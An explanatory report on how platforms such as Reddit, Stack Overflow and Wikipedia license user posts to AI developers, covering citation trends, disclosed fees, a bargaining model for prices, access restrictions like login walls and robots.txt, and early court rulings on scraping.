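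Models trained on the openly licensed text did significantly worse on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects, and on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday scenes continue. Performance on HellaSwag depends most on text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports, and Kandpal and colleagues say that the Common Pile has little of it. An openly licensed textbook can explain how a pump works, but it's less likely to include the tip that tapping a stuck float switch with a spoon handle can free it.

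The researchers also trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens from the collection. It beat models with similar training budgets, including Meta's first LLaMA, on more than half of the benchmarks and was especially good at programming. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests, but the Common Pile is too small for a fair comparison at that scale. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times even to reach 2 trillion tokens.

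The Common Pile includes Stack Exchange, Wikimedia's English-language wikis and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. So although the experiment is evidence that a developer can do without much of the unlicensed web, it is not evidence that a developer can do without user-generated platforms.

Another possible substitute is synthetic data, which is text that AI models write for training other models. Developers can generate it with computing power instead of collecting more human writing. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that it can't fully replace varied real-world data, especially for unusual cases and new subjects, and that nobody has measured how far the substitution can go. Rephrasing existing repair tips can't reveal a fault in an appliance that went on sale after the model's training ended.

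Synthetic text can also hide dependence on a leading source. If the model that generated it learned from Reddit, a developer that buys no Reddit data may still use what Reddit's users wrote. Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text from the Common Pile because it is unclear whether a company can openly license text from a model that learned from unlicensed material.

### The falls in Reddit citations

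ChatGPT's citations of Reddit have fallen sharply twice. Each fall may be a natural experiment, in which a real-world event removes a source while other things stay roughly the same. In the first, in September 2025, the share of ChatGPT's answers that cited Reddit fell from nearly 60% to about 10%. Wikipedia's share fell at the same time, from more than 55% to less than 20%, according to Semrush figures that the marketing agency Stan Ventures reports. Perplexity's citations changed only slightly.

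A change at Google may have caused the drop in ChatGPT's Reddit citations. Around 10 September 2025, Google removed a setting that let software fetch up to 100 search results in one request. According to Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained*, the analyst Kevin Indig argued that this probably made it harder for OpenAI's data suppliers to reach the lower results, where Reddit threads often appear. That would fit Peec AI's later finding that some of ChatGPT's suppliers scrape Google. If Indig is right, ChatGPT cited Reddit less because it found fewer Reddit threads, not because OpenAI had found better sources.

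Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell a second time in August 2026, from 3.83% to 0.52%. Promptwatch, the company that tracked it, found that the share dropped from nearly 4% to around 2.5% on 8 August and fell below 1% on 14 August.

ChatGPT's search method had also changed on 8 August. The share of its queries restricted to one named website rose from 0.37% to 16.8% in a day, and the average number of queries per answer rose from 1.08 to 1.83. This may explain the first step, but Search Engine Journal points out that the larger second step came six days later, when the share of restricted queries was stable. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, found no sign that OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to avoid Reddit, although OpenAI keeps its instructions to ChatGPT hidden.

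Promptwatch calls the size of the second fall provisional because it can't rule out a fault in its own data collection. According to Axios, it also found much smaller declines over the same period in Google's AI Overviews (11%) and AI Mode (31%). A general loss of useful material on Reddit would probably have affected Google's products more.

It is also unclear which sites took Reddit's place. On-Page.ai's *Reddit lost 86% of its ChatGPT citations. Here's who actually took them* (2026) points to product documentation and help centres, whose share of ChatGPT's citations rose from 2% to 32% in one practitioner's data. But those data compare two versions of OpenAI's model, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so much of the change could have come before August. The article's claim that Wikipedia gained when Reddit fell in 2025 conflicts with Semrush's figures.

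AI systems may continue to use a platform's content even if they cite it less often. Linehan (2026), in *Why ChatGPT Cites One Page Over Another (Study of 1.4M Prompts)*, found that ChatGPT appears to receive Reddit threads through both a dedicated feed and ordinary search. It cited only 1.93% of the 16 million results from that feed, compared with 88% of ordinary search results. The feed accounted for 67.8% of all the pages that ChatGPT retrieved but didn't cite. Linehan, who works for Ahrefs, concludes that ChatGPT learns extensively from Reddit without crediting it. The data can't establish that, because ChatGPT may have seen only the titles or short extracts of many threads. They do show that Reddit could lose most of its citations while its text continued to reach the model.

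Promptwatch's figures count links and don't measure whether the answers got better or worse. Even a comparison of answers from July and late August would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI announced on 6 August that it was updating the model for paying users to make it more factually reliable. A proper test would put the same questions to the same version of ChatGPT with and without access to Reddit, and have people grade the answers without knowing which were which. Until someone runs such a test, the August fall is good evidence that Reddit's citation share can change within days, but not that ChatGPT can do without Reddit.

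### Which content is hard to replace

Sources of widely repeated facts are the easiest to replace. If hundreds of pages give the boiling point of a liquid or define compound interest, losing the most cited one removes almost no information. Conductor's *Reddit AI Citations Are Dropping. Here's How Brands Win the Visibility Back* lists reference facts, financial definitions, clinical advice and tasks with an official manual as areas where chatbots cite other sources over Reddit. Conductor, which sells tools for tracking AI citations, gives examples but no figures.

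News reports are hard to replace for a short time after an event. When Fan and colleagues removed news sites from the training text, scores on questions about political claims and changes over time didn't fall, which they attribute to other sites carrying the same facts. Those copies take time to appear. A chatbot answering a question an hour after an earthquake may have only one or two local reports to retrieve, and training on older text won't help. A week later, any one of those reports may be easy to replace.

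First-hand experience has fewer substitutes than product specifications do. An official product page can give a battery's capacity, but its author has little reason to describe how the battery performs after two winters. Conductor found that Reddit's share of citations across several chatbots halved from 2.02% to 1.01% between October 2025 and January 2026, while the share of answers that cited only Reddit rose by 31%. It sorted 145,662 questions by type: about 36% concerned opinions and trade-offs, such as whether a product is worth buying, a third were requests for the best option for a particular need, and another quarter were requests for information, including help with faults and workarounds.

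These figures suggest that chatbots use Reddit for first-hand experience when they cite little else. However, Conductor describes its sample in one place as questions whose answers cited Reddit and in another as questions whose answers cited only Reddit. Even when an answer has only one link, other pages might have supported it. Owners also post reviews on YouTube, Facebook and specialist forums, so a chatbot might replace Reddit with those. As in the example of the two forums, the loss would be much greater if the chatbot could use none of these sites.

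Niche troubleshooting advice is probably the hardest to replace. Manuals, videos and dozens of threads cover a common dishwasher fault, but a fault that affects one model after a particular software update may be described in only one post. The manufacturer's documentation may not cover it, and other sites have little reason to copy the post. If that post disappears, the system loses the answer, but its average score over thousands of questions will hardly change.

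## What platforms license and how the price is set

A platform can charge AI developers for posts that other sites don't duplicate. But a developer that refuses to pay may still be able to crawl the posts or buy them from a scraper, so the fee depends on what a licence adds to the access the developer already has.

### The parts of a data licence

A data licence can let a company train on posts, retrieve them for answers and display them to users. Google's licence with Reddit appears to cover all three. When the companies announced it in February 2024, Google said that access to Reddit's API would help it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit's content, according to mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*.

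A developer can keep using a model trained on ten years of Reddit posts after the licence ends, unless the contract requires it to retire the model. But a right to retrieve new posts is worth nothing once the feed stops. A developer renewing a licence therefore has less reason to pay for the archive than it did the first time, and is mainly buying new posts and permission to show them.

Reddit delivers licensed content through continuous API access and quarterly bulk transfers, according to its IPO registration statement. Continuous access suits retrieval, because answering a question about yesterday's software update requires recent posts, while bulk transfers suit training, which usually runs on a fixed collection. The price also depends on the user, since Reddit keeps API access free for non-commercial users below a certain volume, according to BetaNews' *Google can now train AI with Reddit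 posts*.

A licence can also impose duties. A Reddit licensee, for example, has to keep checking its stored copies against the site so that it can remove anything deleted there. Other clauses set how long the licence lasts and whether the platform may sell the same rights to the developer's rivals.

Some of the payment may not be in cash. Under the deal that Reddit and OpenAI announced in May 2024, Reddit builds features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI became a Reddit advertising partner. Three months earlier, Robison (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, held 8.7% of Reddit, potentially worth around $435 million. OpenAI said its chief operating officer led the negotiations and its independent directors approved the deal.

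### What Reddit has disclosed

In January 2024 Reddit signed data licences worth a total of $203.0 million, with terms of two to three years, according to the registration statement it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that February. This is the firmest figure for any of these deals. Reddit expected at least $66.4 million of the total as revenue in 2024, according to Sacra's *Reddit Becomes AI Training Data Provider*, which left at most $136.6 million for later years. Accountants use the term "remaining performance obligations" for revenue under signed contracts for services that a company has yet to deliver.

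Reddit's filing did not break the $203 million down by customer. The total does not include OpenAI's fees, because OpenAI announced its deal nearly three months after Reddit filed, although The Keyword's *Reddit explores new AI content-sharing deal with Google* counts OpenAI among the buyers.

The fees for individual developers are press estimates. 404 Media cites a Reuters report that Google pays Reddit $60 million a year, and CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025) puts OpenAI's fee at around $70 million. At $60 million a year, a three-year Google contract would account for $180 million of the $203 million, leaving $23 million for all the other customers that January. A two-year contract would leave $83 million.

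Reddit's accounts are a rough check on these estimates. Reddit reports licensing fees within "other revenue", which also includes paid subscriptions and virtual goods. The table shows this revenue by year, and the last two rows are sums of rounded quarterly results.

| Period | Other revenue | Share of Reddit's total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $115 million | 8.8% |
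| 2025 | $140 million | 6.4% |
| January to September 2026 | $130 million | 5.5% |

Reddit's other revenue rose by $100 million in the year the licences began. If subscriptions and virtual goods still brought in about $15 million in 2025, licensing earned roughly $125 million. The two press estimates add up to $130 million, which is close enough to make them plausible. One of them may be a little high, because the $125 million would also include payments from Reddit's smaller licensees.

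Reddit's other revenue was $36 million in the third quarter of 2025, only 7% more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Here’s What I Got Epically Wrong About Reddit* (2025). Growth then rose to 24% in the second quarter of 2026 and 35% in the third, when this revenue reached $48 million (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Reddit had announced no new deal with a large developer, so the increase must have come from rising payments under existing contracts, from smaller customers or from other products counted in this revenue. Advertising grew faster, so licensing has become a smaller part of the business since 2024.

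### Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and the news

Stack Overflow signed licences with Google and OpenAI in the same months of 2024 as Reddit, but neither side published the price. Its bargaining position was weaker than Reddit's in one respect, because its users' answers carry a Creative Commons licence and the company had for years released them all as a free download. In July 2024 it moved the download behind a login and asked people to confirm that they would not use it to train a language model. A developer that pays gets recent answers in a convenient form and less legal uncertainty about how to credit the authors, but it could already have downloaded most of the archive for free.

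Wikipedia's text is free to everyone, including AI companies. The Wikimedia Foundation's paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, charges for delivery, which includes a feed of edits as they happen, complete copies in a consistent format, and an uptime guarantee. Google became a customer in 2022, and in January 2026 the Foundation also named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers. The service earned about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, less than 2% of the Foundation's revenue. Customers will not pay much more for delivery than it would cost them to download and clean the pages themselves.

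News publishers generally own the copyright in what their staff write, so they can sell a right that Reddit doesn't have. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI would pay its parent company, News Corp, more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025, the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. If these estimates are right, a large news group's annual fee is somewhat lower than what Google pays Reddit, but of the same order of magnitude.

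### Exclusive on paper and exclusive in effect

An exclusive licence would bar a platform from supplying the developer's rivals. Reddit and Stack Overflow each licensed their posts to both Google and OpenAI, so neither can have promised either company exclusive training rights. Wikimedia Enterprise will sell to anyone.

| Deal | Sum | Origin of the figure | Exclusive on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year | Press estimate | Not for training |
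| Reddit and OpenAI | About $70 million a year | Press estimate | Not for training |
| Stack Overflow with Google and OpenAI | Unpublished | None | Not for training |
| Wikimedia Enterprise, all customers | About $3.4 million in 2023–24 | Wikimedia Foundation | No |
| News Corp and OpenAI | Over $250 million in five years | Press estimate | Terms unpublished |
| The New York Times and Amazon | $20 million to $25 million a year | Press estimate | Terms unpublished |

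Reddit cannot sell full exclusivity over its users' posts because its user agreement gives it only a non-exclusive licence. Someone who posts a repair tip can still post the same words elsewhere or license them to another company. Reddit can, however, promise to keep rivals off its own site and feed.

A deal may still leave only one company with access. In the summer of 2024 Reddit changed its robots.txt file to disallow all crawlers, and Google became the only search engine that could still show recent Reddit results. Willison (2024) observed that a request sent through one of Google's testing tools seemed to receive a more permissive file. He thought the licence was the likely reason but noted that nobody had confirmed it. Reddit denied any connection, saying that it had been talking to several search engines and that some would not make enforceable promises about AI use. Both accounts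 are consistent with Google having access because it had agreed to terms that others had not. The contracts are private, and MarketBeat (2026) noted that Reddit gave investors little detail on exclusivity or licensing economics when it reported results in April 2026.

This kind of exclusivity can begin or end without any change to a contract. It ends when a second company pays for access or gets it another way. Whether a platform would earn more by selling to only one developer is a question for competition economics.

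### The price as a bargain

Reddit negotiates each fee for its posts, as no public market sets the price. The fee depends largely on what each side can expect if the talks fail.

Let W be the value of the data to the developer with a licence, and A the value of what it could get without one, by crawling, using other forums or buying scraped results, less the legal risk of doing so. The most the developer will pay is W − A. On the platform's side, let k be what the licence costs it, mainly visits lost to AI answers that use its posts, and r what it would lose if talks broke down. The least it will accept is k − r. If the two sides split the gain from a deal equally, as in the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for bargainers in symmetrical positions, the price is

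P = ½ × [(W − A) + (k − r)]

Suppose a platform's posts are worth $100 million a year to a developer, which could get $60 million of that value without a licence. Granting the licence would cost the platform $20 million in lost visits. If the platform loses nothing when talks fail, the developer will pay up to $40 million, the platform will accept $20 million or more, and they settle at the midpoint of $30 million.

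Now suppose that the developer also runs a search engine, and that a breakdown in talks would cost the platform $30 million a year in search visits. The platform's minimum price would then be −$10 million, meaning it would pay up to $10 million to keep the deal. The price falls to $15 million, although the posts are worth as much as before.

Google's position resembles this second case. Google said in 2024 that the Reddit licence did not change its use of content that anyone could crawl, so it was paying only for what the crawl could not provide. It also supplied about half of Reddit's traffic in 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Reddit: Search Traffic Flat, AI Not Traffic Driver*. OpenAI had no search engine to offer when it signed, and it reportedly pays more than Google. The formula would predict this, but the gap between the two estimated payments is small, and OpenAI's deal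 includes advertising and access to its models.

The platform can raise the price by reducing A, the value of what the developer can get without a licence. If technical blocks cut A from $60 million to $20 million in the second case, the price rises from $15 million to $35 million. This gives Reddit an incentive to sue scrapers and require logins. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, reports that Reddit is testing a logged-in-only site partly to keep AI companies from scraping it.

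A decline in search visits also raises the price, because a platform that has already lost most of these visits loses less if talks fail. If r falls from $30 million to $10 million, the price in the example rises again, to $45 million. The Next Web's *Reddit may cut Google off from its content* describes the old exchange, in which publishers let Google crawl their pages and Google sent readers back. Publishers have more reason to ask for money once Google sends fewer readers.

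Reddit could still lose advertising revenue worth several times the $60 million that Google reportedly pays for the licence. According to Rijo, people who log in or use the app bring in more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience. Everyone else therefore accounts for less than 20% of its advertising revenue, which was about $2.9 billion over the last four quarters, or under $600 million. Not all of those visitors come from Google, though some people who now log in first arrived through a search.

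Google could easily afford a higher fee. It plans to spend up to $205 billion this year on data centres and other capital projects, according to Newsroom America's *Google and Reddit Both Stumble as AI Search Eats the Web's Traffic* (2026), and the $60 million fee is about 0.03% of that. Google's ability to manage without the licence limits the price, but nobody outside the company has measured that ability.

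Selling to more developers would strengthen Reddit's bargaining position with Google only indirectly. Because the licences are non-exclusive, Reddit would collect another developer's fee whether or not Google renewed. But with more customers, Reddit would rely less on any one of them, and if Google let its licence lapse, it would lack a licence that other developers had.

### Flat fees and payment by use

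Under a flat annual fee, a developer pays nothing extra for each additional answer based on Reddit posts. The platform's income is predictable, but it doesn't rise if a chatbot starts using the posts ten times as often. Usage-based pricing ties the payment to a measure of use, and the choice of measure can matter more than the rate.

ykevinzhang (2026), in *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos*, gives the example of Pay Per Crawl, a service from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that lets a site charge a crawler for each page it fetches. That is easy to count, because the site sees every request. But a developer might fetch a page once and use the stored copy in thousands of answers, unless the terms forbid it. A fee per retrieval or per citation follows the answers more closely, but the developer holds the records, so the platform would need a right to audit them.

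Linehan's figures for ChatGPT's Reddit feed suggest that a contract that paid for each retrieved result would have about 52 times as many billable uses as one that paid for each citation.

The developer also controls how often it uses a source. If OpenAI had paid per citation in August 2026, and the total number of citations had stayed the same, Reddit's fee would have fallen by 86% within the month. Charging per use also gives the developer a reason to prefer free sources. A platform can protect itself with a guaranteed minimum plus a charge for heavy use, though the developer will probably want a lower rate in return. Training is even harder to price by use, because nobody can trace a model's answer to the posts behind it.

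### The Reddit renewal dispute

Reddit began to seek usage-based terms well before its first contract with Google was due to end. On 17 September 2025, Bloomberg reported that the two companies were in early talks on a new agreement. According to *Reddit Reportedly Seeks New Deal With Google For AI Content* (Kumaresan, 2025), Reddit wanted a part in Google's future AI training and search features. Executives were considering what Bloomberg called dynamic pricing, in which Reddit would earn more as its posts became more important to AI answers.

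Besides money, Reddit wanted Google to encourage its users to contribute to Reddit's forums, according to CJR, so that search traffic would help produce the posts that future models train on. This would benefit both companies, because if people get their answers from Google and never visit Reddit, fewer of them will write the new posts that make a renewed licence worth buying.

On 22 July 2026, while talks were still going on, The Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit had discussed cutting off Google's access to its content for AI, and Reddit's shares fell by about 9%. Reddit replied that it was approaching negotiations "by focusing on doing what's best for Reddit" (EMARKETER, *Reddit reportedly weighs ending Google content licensing deal*). Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, had earlier told investors that the partnerships with Google and OpenAI were "very meaningful to us" (Quartz,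 2026).

Reddit's threat could mean ending the licence, which would stop the API feed and withdraw permission to train, or blocking Google's main crawler. Blocking the crawler typically removes a site from ordinary search results as well as from AI summaries (Shopifreaks, *Reddit weighs cutting off Google’s AI access*, 2026). Ending the licence would cost Reddit the fee, but blocking the crawler would risk its much larger advertising income from search visitors, which makes it the less believable threat. USA Today, Politico, Reuters, The Economist and the magazine publisher People Inc. were considering similar steps. Google would find the lost material harder to replace if several of them acted together than if Reddit acted alone.

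Reddit announced no new deal when it reported its results on 30 July, and its shares fell by 21% the next day, their largest one-day drop since the company went public. Huffman declined to comment on the status of new agreements but said that the market for Reddit's data went beyond Google and OpenAI. The chief operating officer, Jen Wong, said that Reddit was talking to its partners. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reports that, besides fees, executives wanted chatbots to name Reddit and direct people to the site when answering from its posts.

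Investors were clearly disappointed about licensing, but the fall in the share price is a poor measure of what a deal is worth. Analysts were also worried about user growth and visits from Google search, which affect the whole advertising business.

Reddit announced no new agreement with Google in its 29 October results either. It warned that search referrals were still falling and said it planned to push more visitors to log in. In the formula, falling referrals reduce what Reddit would lose if talks broke down, and logins reduce what Google can get without a licence. Both should help Reddit in the negotiations, though they should also shrink its audience somewhat. In November ykevinzhang, an investment writer, urged Reddit to charge for its data more aggressively.

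Neither side had announced a renewal by early December 2026. If Google's contract was among those signed in January 2024 and runs for the full three years, it will end in January 2027. A two-year contract would already have expired, and Google could be paying under an undisclosed extension.

### Collective licensing

Most websites are too small to negotiate with Google or OpenAI. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard launched in September 2025 with the support of Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and People Inc., is meant to give them a way to ask for payment. A site's robots.txt file links to machine-readable licence terms. These may allow free use or require credit, a subscription, a fee per crawl or a fee each time a model uses the content in an answer. The non-profit RSL Collective can negotiate and collect payments for its members. CJR compares the collective to ASCAP and BMI, the American societies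 that license music for many songwriters at once.

A collective saves on negotiating costs, and it can also raise the price. In the example of the two overlapping repair forums, an AI system loses 1 point without one forum and 10 points without both. If each point is worth $1 million and the developer already has the other forum, it will pay either forum at most $1 million, so separate deals can bring in as little as $2 million in total. If the forums sell only as a pair, the developer will pay up to $10 million. A member could still be tempted to leave, because once one forum sells on its own, the developer needs the other much less.

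AI licensing resembles music licensing only in part. A radio station can log each song it plays, and songwriters have long had a legal right to payment for broadcasts. An AI developer can log each retrieval but not a model's use of its training data, and courts have not settled when training requires permission. Sellers that agree on prices may also face questions under competition law.

RSL depends on developers choosing to honour it, and CJR found in October 2025 that no major AI company had committed to do so. In late 2026 OpenAI and others promised to respect a common signal against training, but that signal lets a site refuse without obliging anyone to pay. Reddit gives up little by supporting RSL while it negotiates its own deals. CJR quotes María Garcia of the news site Implicator.ai, who sees Reddit's support as a sign that even publishers with contracts value standard prices. Reddit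 may also benefit whenever free text becomes scarcer, regardless of how much RSL itself collects.

### Payment for contributors

Reddit does not share its licensing fees with the people who wrote the posts. Its user agreement lets it license their text without paying royalties. BetaNews describes the anger of users who felt that Google was taking their posts. Reddit has a programme that pays some contributors for posts that earn awards and upvotes from other users, not for posts that AI companies use. Before its stock market listing, Reddit let some active users and moderators buy shares at the offer price.

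If Reddit had divided all of its "other" revenue for 2025, about $140 million, equally among the 116 million people who used the site each day that autumn, each would have received around $1.20. Many of them only read, so people who write detailed answers might have earned considerably more if Reddit had paid by usefulness. To do that, Reddit would have to know which posts its licensees rely on.

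Stack Overflow doesn't pay its contributors for AI use either. After its 2024 deal with OpenAI, some contributors tried to delete or deface their best answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended accounts. Wikipedia's editors also receive nothing, but the fees go to the non-profit that runs the site, and the text stays free for everyone.

By contrast, when HarperCollins licensed some of its non-fiction books to Microsoft in 2024, it asked each author for permission and offered them $2,500 per title, half of the fee, for a three-year term. A book has a known author, a contract that sets out who may sell which rights, and enough text to be worth a separate payment. A Reddit comment lacks all three, which helps explain why so few of the deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid the original creators.

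## How platforms restrict access, and what courts allow

A platform can charge developers for its users' posts only if it can keep out those who don't pay. Control of access is the power to decide who may fetch pages, how many and for what purpose. It differs from owning the content. Reddit owns the copyright in very few of the posts on its site, but it runs the servers that deliver all of them. The author of the dishwasher tip holds the copyright in it but has no say over which crawlers may visit.

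A platform's control over its site doesn't extend to copies elsewhere. Google's results pages, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive all hold text from Reddit. To keep scrapers away from those copies, Reddit needs either the cooperation of the organizations that hold them or the help of a court.

### Five tools, from terms of use to login walls

Terms of use are the cheapest way for a platform to restrict access. The platform forbids anyone to collect its pages automatically or train a model on them, and relies on the threat of a lawsuit. Terms can draw distinctions that software can't, such as between a search crawler and a training crawler that fetch pages in the same way. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at a hearing in March 2026, a lawyer for Anthropic agreed that Reddit's user agreement lets bots onto the site but forbids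 scraping. Terms are weakest against visitors who never agreed to them. US courts enforce them more readily when a visitor has clicked "I agree" than when the site only links to them at the bottom of a page.

Robots.txt works only on crawlers that obey it, and under the 2022 technical standard for the file, its rules "are not a form of access authorization". Such signals carry more legal weight in the European Union, where companies may mine public text for commercial purposes unless the rightholder has opted out in a machine-readable way. However, Reddit writes its own robots.txt file, even though users hold the rights to most of the posts.

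An API quota limits how much data a program can request. Since 2023 Reddit has allowed a registered app 100 free requests a minute. The site now holds more than 27 billion posts and comments (Fischer, 2026, *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search*). At the free rate, an app that received 100 posts or comments per request would take about five years to copy them all.

Reddit's API terms deter large AI developers much more than its price per request does, because the terms forbid training a model on the data without permission. At Reddit's 2023 price of $0.24 per 1,000 requests, the 270 million requests needed would cost about $65,000, whereas Google reportedly pays $60 million a year for its licence.

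Bot detection looks for signs that a visitor is a program, such as many requests from one address. In January 2025, Google launched SearchGuard, which sends unfamiliar visitors a challenge, a small piece of code to run. An ordinary browser runs it without the user noticing, but most automated systems fail and get no results. Google says that SearchGuard stopped the scraping company SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi then learned to disguise its queries and to share one browser's solved challenge with others.

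Scrapers' workarounds don't always last. When Google limited the number of results per request in 2025, the data supplier DataForSEO found a workaround that cut its costs by 80%. Google blocked it within five days, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*.

A login wall is the strongest of these tools, because the platform can tie every request to an account and limit or close that account. The account holder has also agreed to the terms of use. But a login wall turns away casual readers as well as scrapers, so platforms that earn money from advertising have usually tried the other tools first.

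### From free APIs to login walls

In February 2023, Twitter (renamed X that July) announced that it would end free access to its API. Its new plans charged $100 a month to read 10,000 posts and $5,000 a month to read a million, and plans for large customers reportedly started at $42,000 a month. In July it also limited how many posts people could read each day, at first to 600 for most unpaid accounts. Elon Musk blamed the limits on scraping by AI start-ups, according to techyes (2023).

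Reddit announced charges for its API in April 2023, and Steve Huffman, its chief executive, presented them partly as a way to make AI companies pay. The charges most hurt developers of apps for reading Reddit, because an app sends requests whenever somebody scrolls or opens a thread. Christian Selig, who made the popular app Apollo, calculated that its 7 billion requests a month would cost about $20 million a year. Apollo and several other apps shut down at the end of June.

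More than 8,000 Reddit communities went private for two days that month in protest, but Reddit kept the charges. It said that 98% of apps would still have free access and that moderators carried out 93% of their actions through Reddit's own site and apps, according to Fortune (2023). These figures don't settle the complaint, because the first counts all apps equally, however many users they have, and moderators may rely on outside tools for their hardest work.

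In the spring of 2023, Stack Overflow stopped publishing its regular download of all users' posts, but it resumed in June after contributors objected. In the summer of 2024, it began requiring a login for the download, and Reddit blocked crawlers.

In October 2023, Reddit denied a report that it might force people to log in to see posts. By July 2026, it required a login for Old Reddit, an earlier version of the site that many longtime users prefer. According to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Require You To Log In To Use Old Reddit*, an employee said Old Reddit lacked the main site's modern security systems.

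On 29 October 2026 Reddit announced that the whole site would become "primarily logged-in". It planned to start tests outside the United States before the end of the year and extend the change gradually. Huffman told shareholders that the move would "protect access to Reddit's extremely valuable corpus of data" and help with advertising and new regulations. That quarter, 76.8 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily users, or 59%, were logged out (Oberoi, 2026, *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it*).

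Reddit told Fischer that most unauthorised scraping takes content that anyone can see without an account, so the planned login wall would cover most of what scrapers take. But Reddit's homepage will stay open, and people who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will still see the page they came for. A scraper that imitates visitors from Google could therefore still collect threads one at a time. The wall also wouldn't affect a scraper that copies Google's results pages, because it never visits Reddit.

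### How much of the web is now restricted

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), still the best-known count of such restrictions, audited 14,000 web domains that supply three widely used training collections, including C4, a cleaned-up selection of Common Crawl pages from 2019. By 2024, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of all the text in C4 and at least 28% of the text from its most actively maintained and important sources. Most of these restrictions were about a year old.

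Terms of use restricted about 45% of C4, far more than robots.txt files did. A developer that obeyed every robots.txt file could therefore still have collected a lot of text from publishers whose terms forbade crawling. Many of these publishers had probably never turned their terms into instructions for crawlers, or had written the terms before anyone trained chatbots on web pages.

Later counts are higher. In the FineWeb-Edu collection, blocked pages made up 8% of the text in January 2025 and more than 20% of the older text by August. The two figures come from different methods, so they show the increase only roughly.

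More than 535 news organisations had blocked AI scraping by October 2023, according to a Washington Post report cited by techyes. By July 2025 more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers, and the company began blocking them by default on new sites. Cloudflare's block goes further than robots.txt because its servers refuse the crawler's request.

None of these counts measures how much text AI developers have lost. Some crawlers ignore robots.txt, and developers keep the copies they made before a site restricted access. A company that crawled widely in 2022 therefore has an archive that a newcomer can't collect in the same way.

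### What researchers, archives and small developers lost

Academics could previously collect 10 million posts a month from Twitter for free. After the change, collecting that many required a plan for large customers that cost at least $42,000 a month. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers in September 2023. According to Reuters, they reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had switched to other platforms. People whose work had suffered were probably more likely to answer, so the survey doesn't show what share of all research was affected.

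Researchers who study Reddit lost access to Pushshift, an independent archive that let them search and download years of posts. Reddit cut off Pushshift's API access in May 2023 and later restored it for moderators only. Reddit still offers free access for non-commercial work, but it sets the terms, so a researcher who wants to study how Reddit treats its users may need Reddit's permission.

Volunteer moderators had also built tools on the free API. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, warned that Reddit could have more spam, misinformation and hate without these volunteers. Losing the tools could therefore have lowered the quality of the posts that AI developers pay for, although nobody seems to have measured this.

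In August 2025 Reddit blocked the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages. Willison noted that the archive could then save only Reddit's homepage. Reddit said it had caught AI companies scraping its posts from the archive's Wayback Machine. Historians and journalists, who had not scraped anything for AI, lost a way to check what a thread contained on a given day. The block also served a legitimate purpose, since the archive could keep posts that their authors had deleted from Reddit.

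Small search engines such as Britain's Mojeek lost access to recent Reddit threads in 2024. They had no AI licence to negotiate and little to offer that Reddit needed. Whether such losses keep rivals out of a market is a question for competition law.

### What the early rulings decide

A platform whose technical barriers fail can sue, but it needs a law that protects text it mostly doesn't own. American platforms have tried anti-hacking law, contract law, trespass, and the ban on bypassing access controls.

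| Case | Main legal basis | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| hiQ v. LinkedIn | Anti-hacking law and contract | hiQ won early rulings on hacking, lost on contract and settled in 2022 |
| X Corp. v. Bright Data | Contract and trespass | Judge dismissed X's claims in May 2024 |
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Contract, trespass and privacy duties | Federal judge returned the case to state court in March 2026 |
| Google v. SerpApi | Bypassing access controls | Judge dismissed the claims in July 2026, and the amended ones in November |
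| Reddit v. SerpApi and Perplexity | Bypassing access controls | Judge let most of the federal claims proceed in July 2026 |

All of these rulings came before trial, most of them on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. A platform that survives the motion still has to prove its case, and one that loses may be able to add the missing facts and try again.

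### Public pages and the anti-hacking law

hiQ Labs, a small analytics company, scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might leave their jobs. In 2017 LinkedIn ordered it to stop, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 law against accessing a computer "without authorization". hiQ sued, and a federal court ordered LinkedIn to let it continue while the case went on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that order in 2019 and again in 2022. The judges reasoned that a visitor can lack authorisation only where a site has some kind of gate, such as a password, and that a page open to everyone has none.

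The judges also wrote that letting LinkedIn decide, on any basis, who else might collect its users' data could create "information monopolies" that harmed the public. LinkedIn didn't own the data, showed it to the public and used it for its own business.

hiQ lost in the end. In November 2022 the trial court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors use fake accounts. A month later it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site. Developers who cite the early rulings as permission to scrape public pages often leave this out. The Ninth Circuit had decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the anti-hacking law applied, and that an interim ban on scraping would hurt hiQ far more than continued scraping would hurt LinkedIn. LinkedIn later won on contract.

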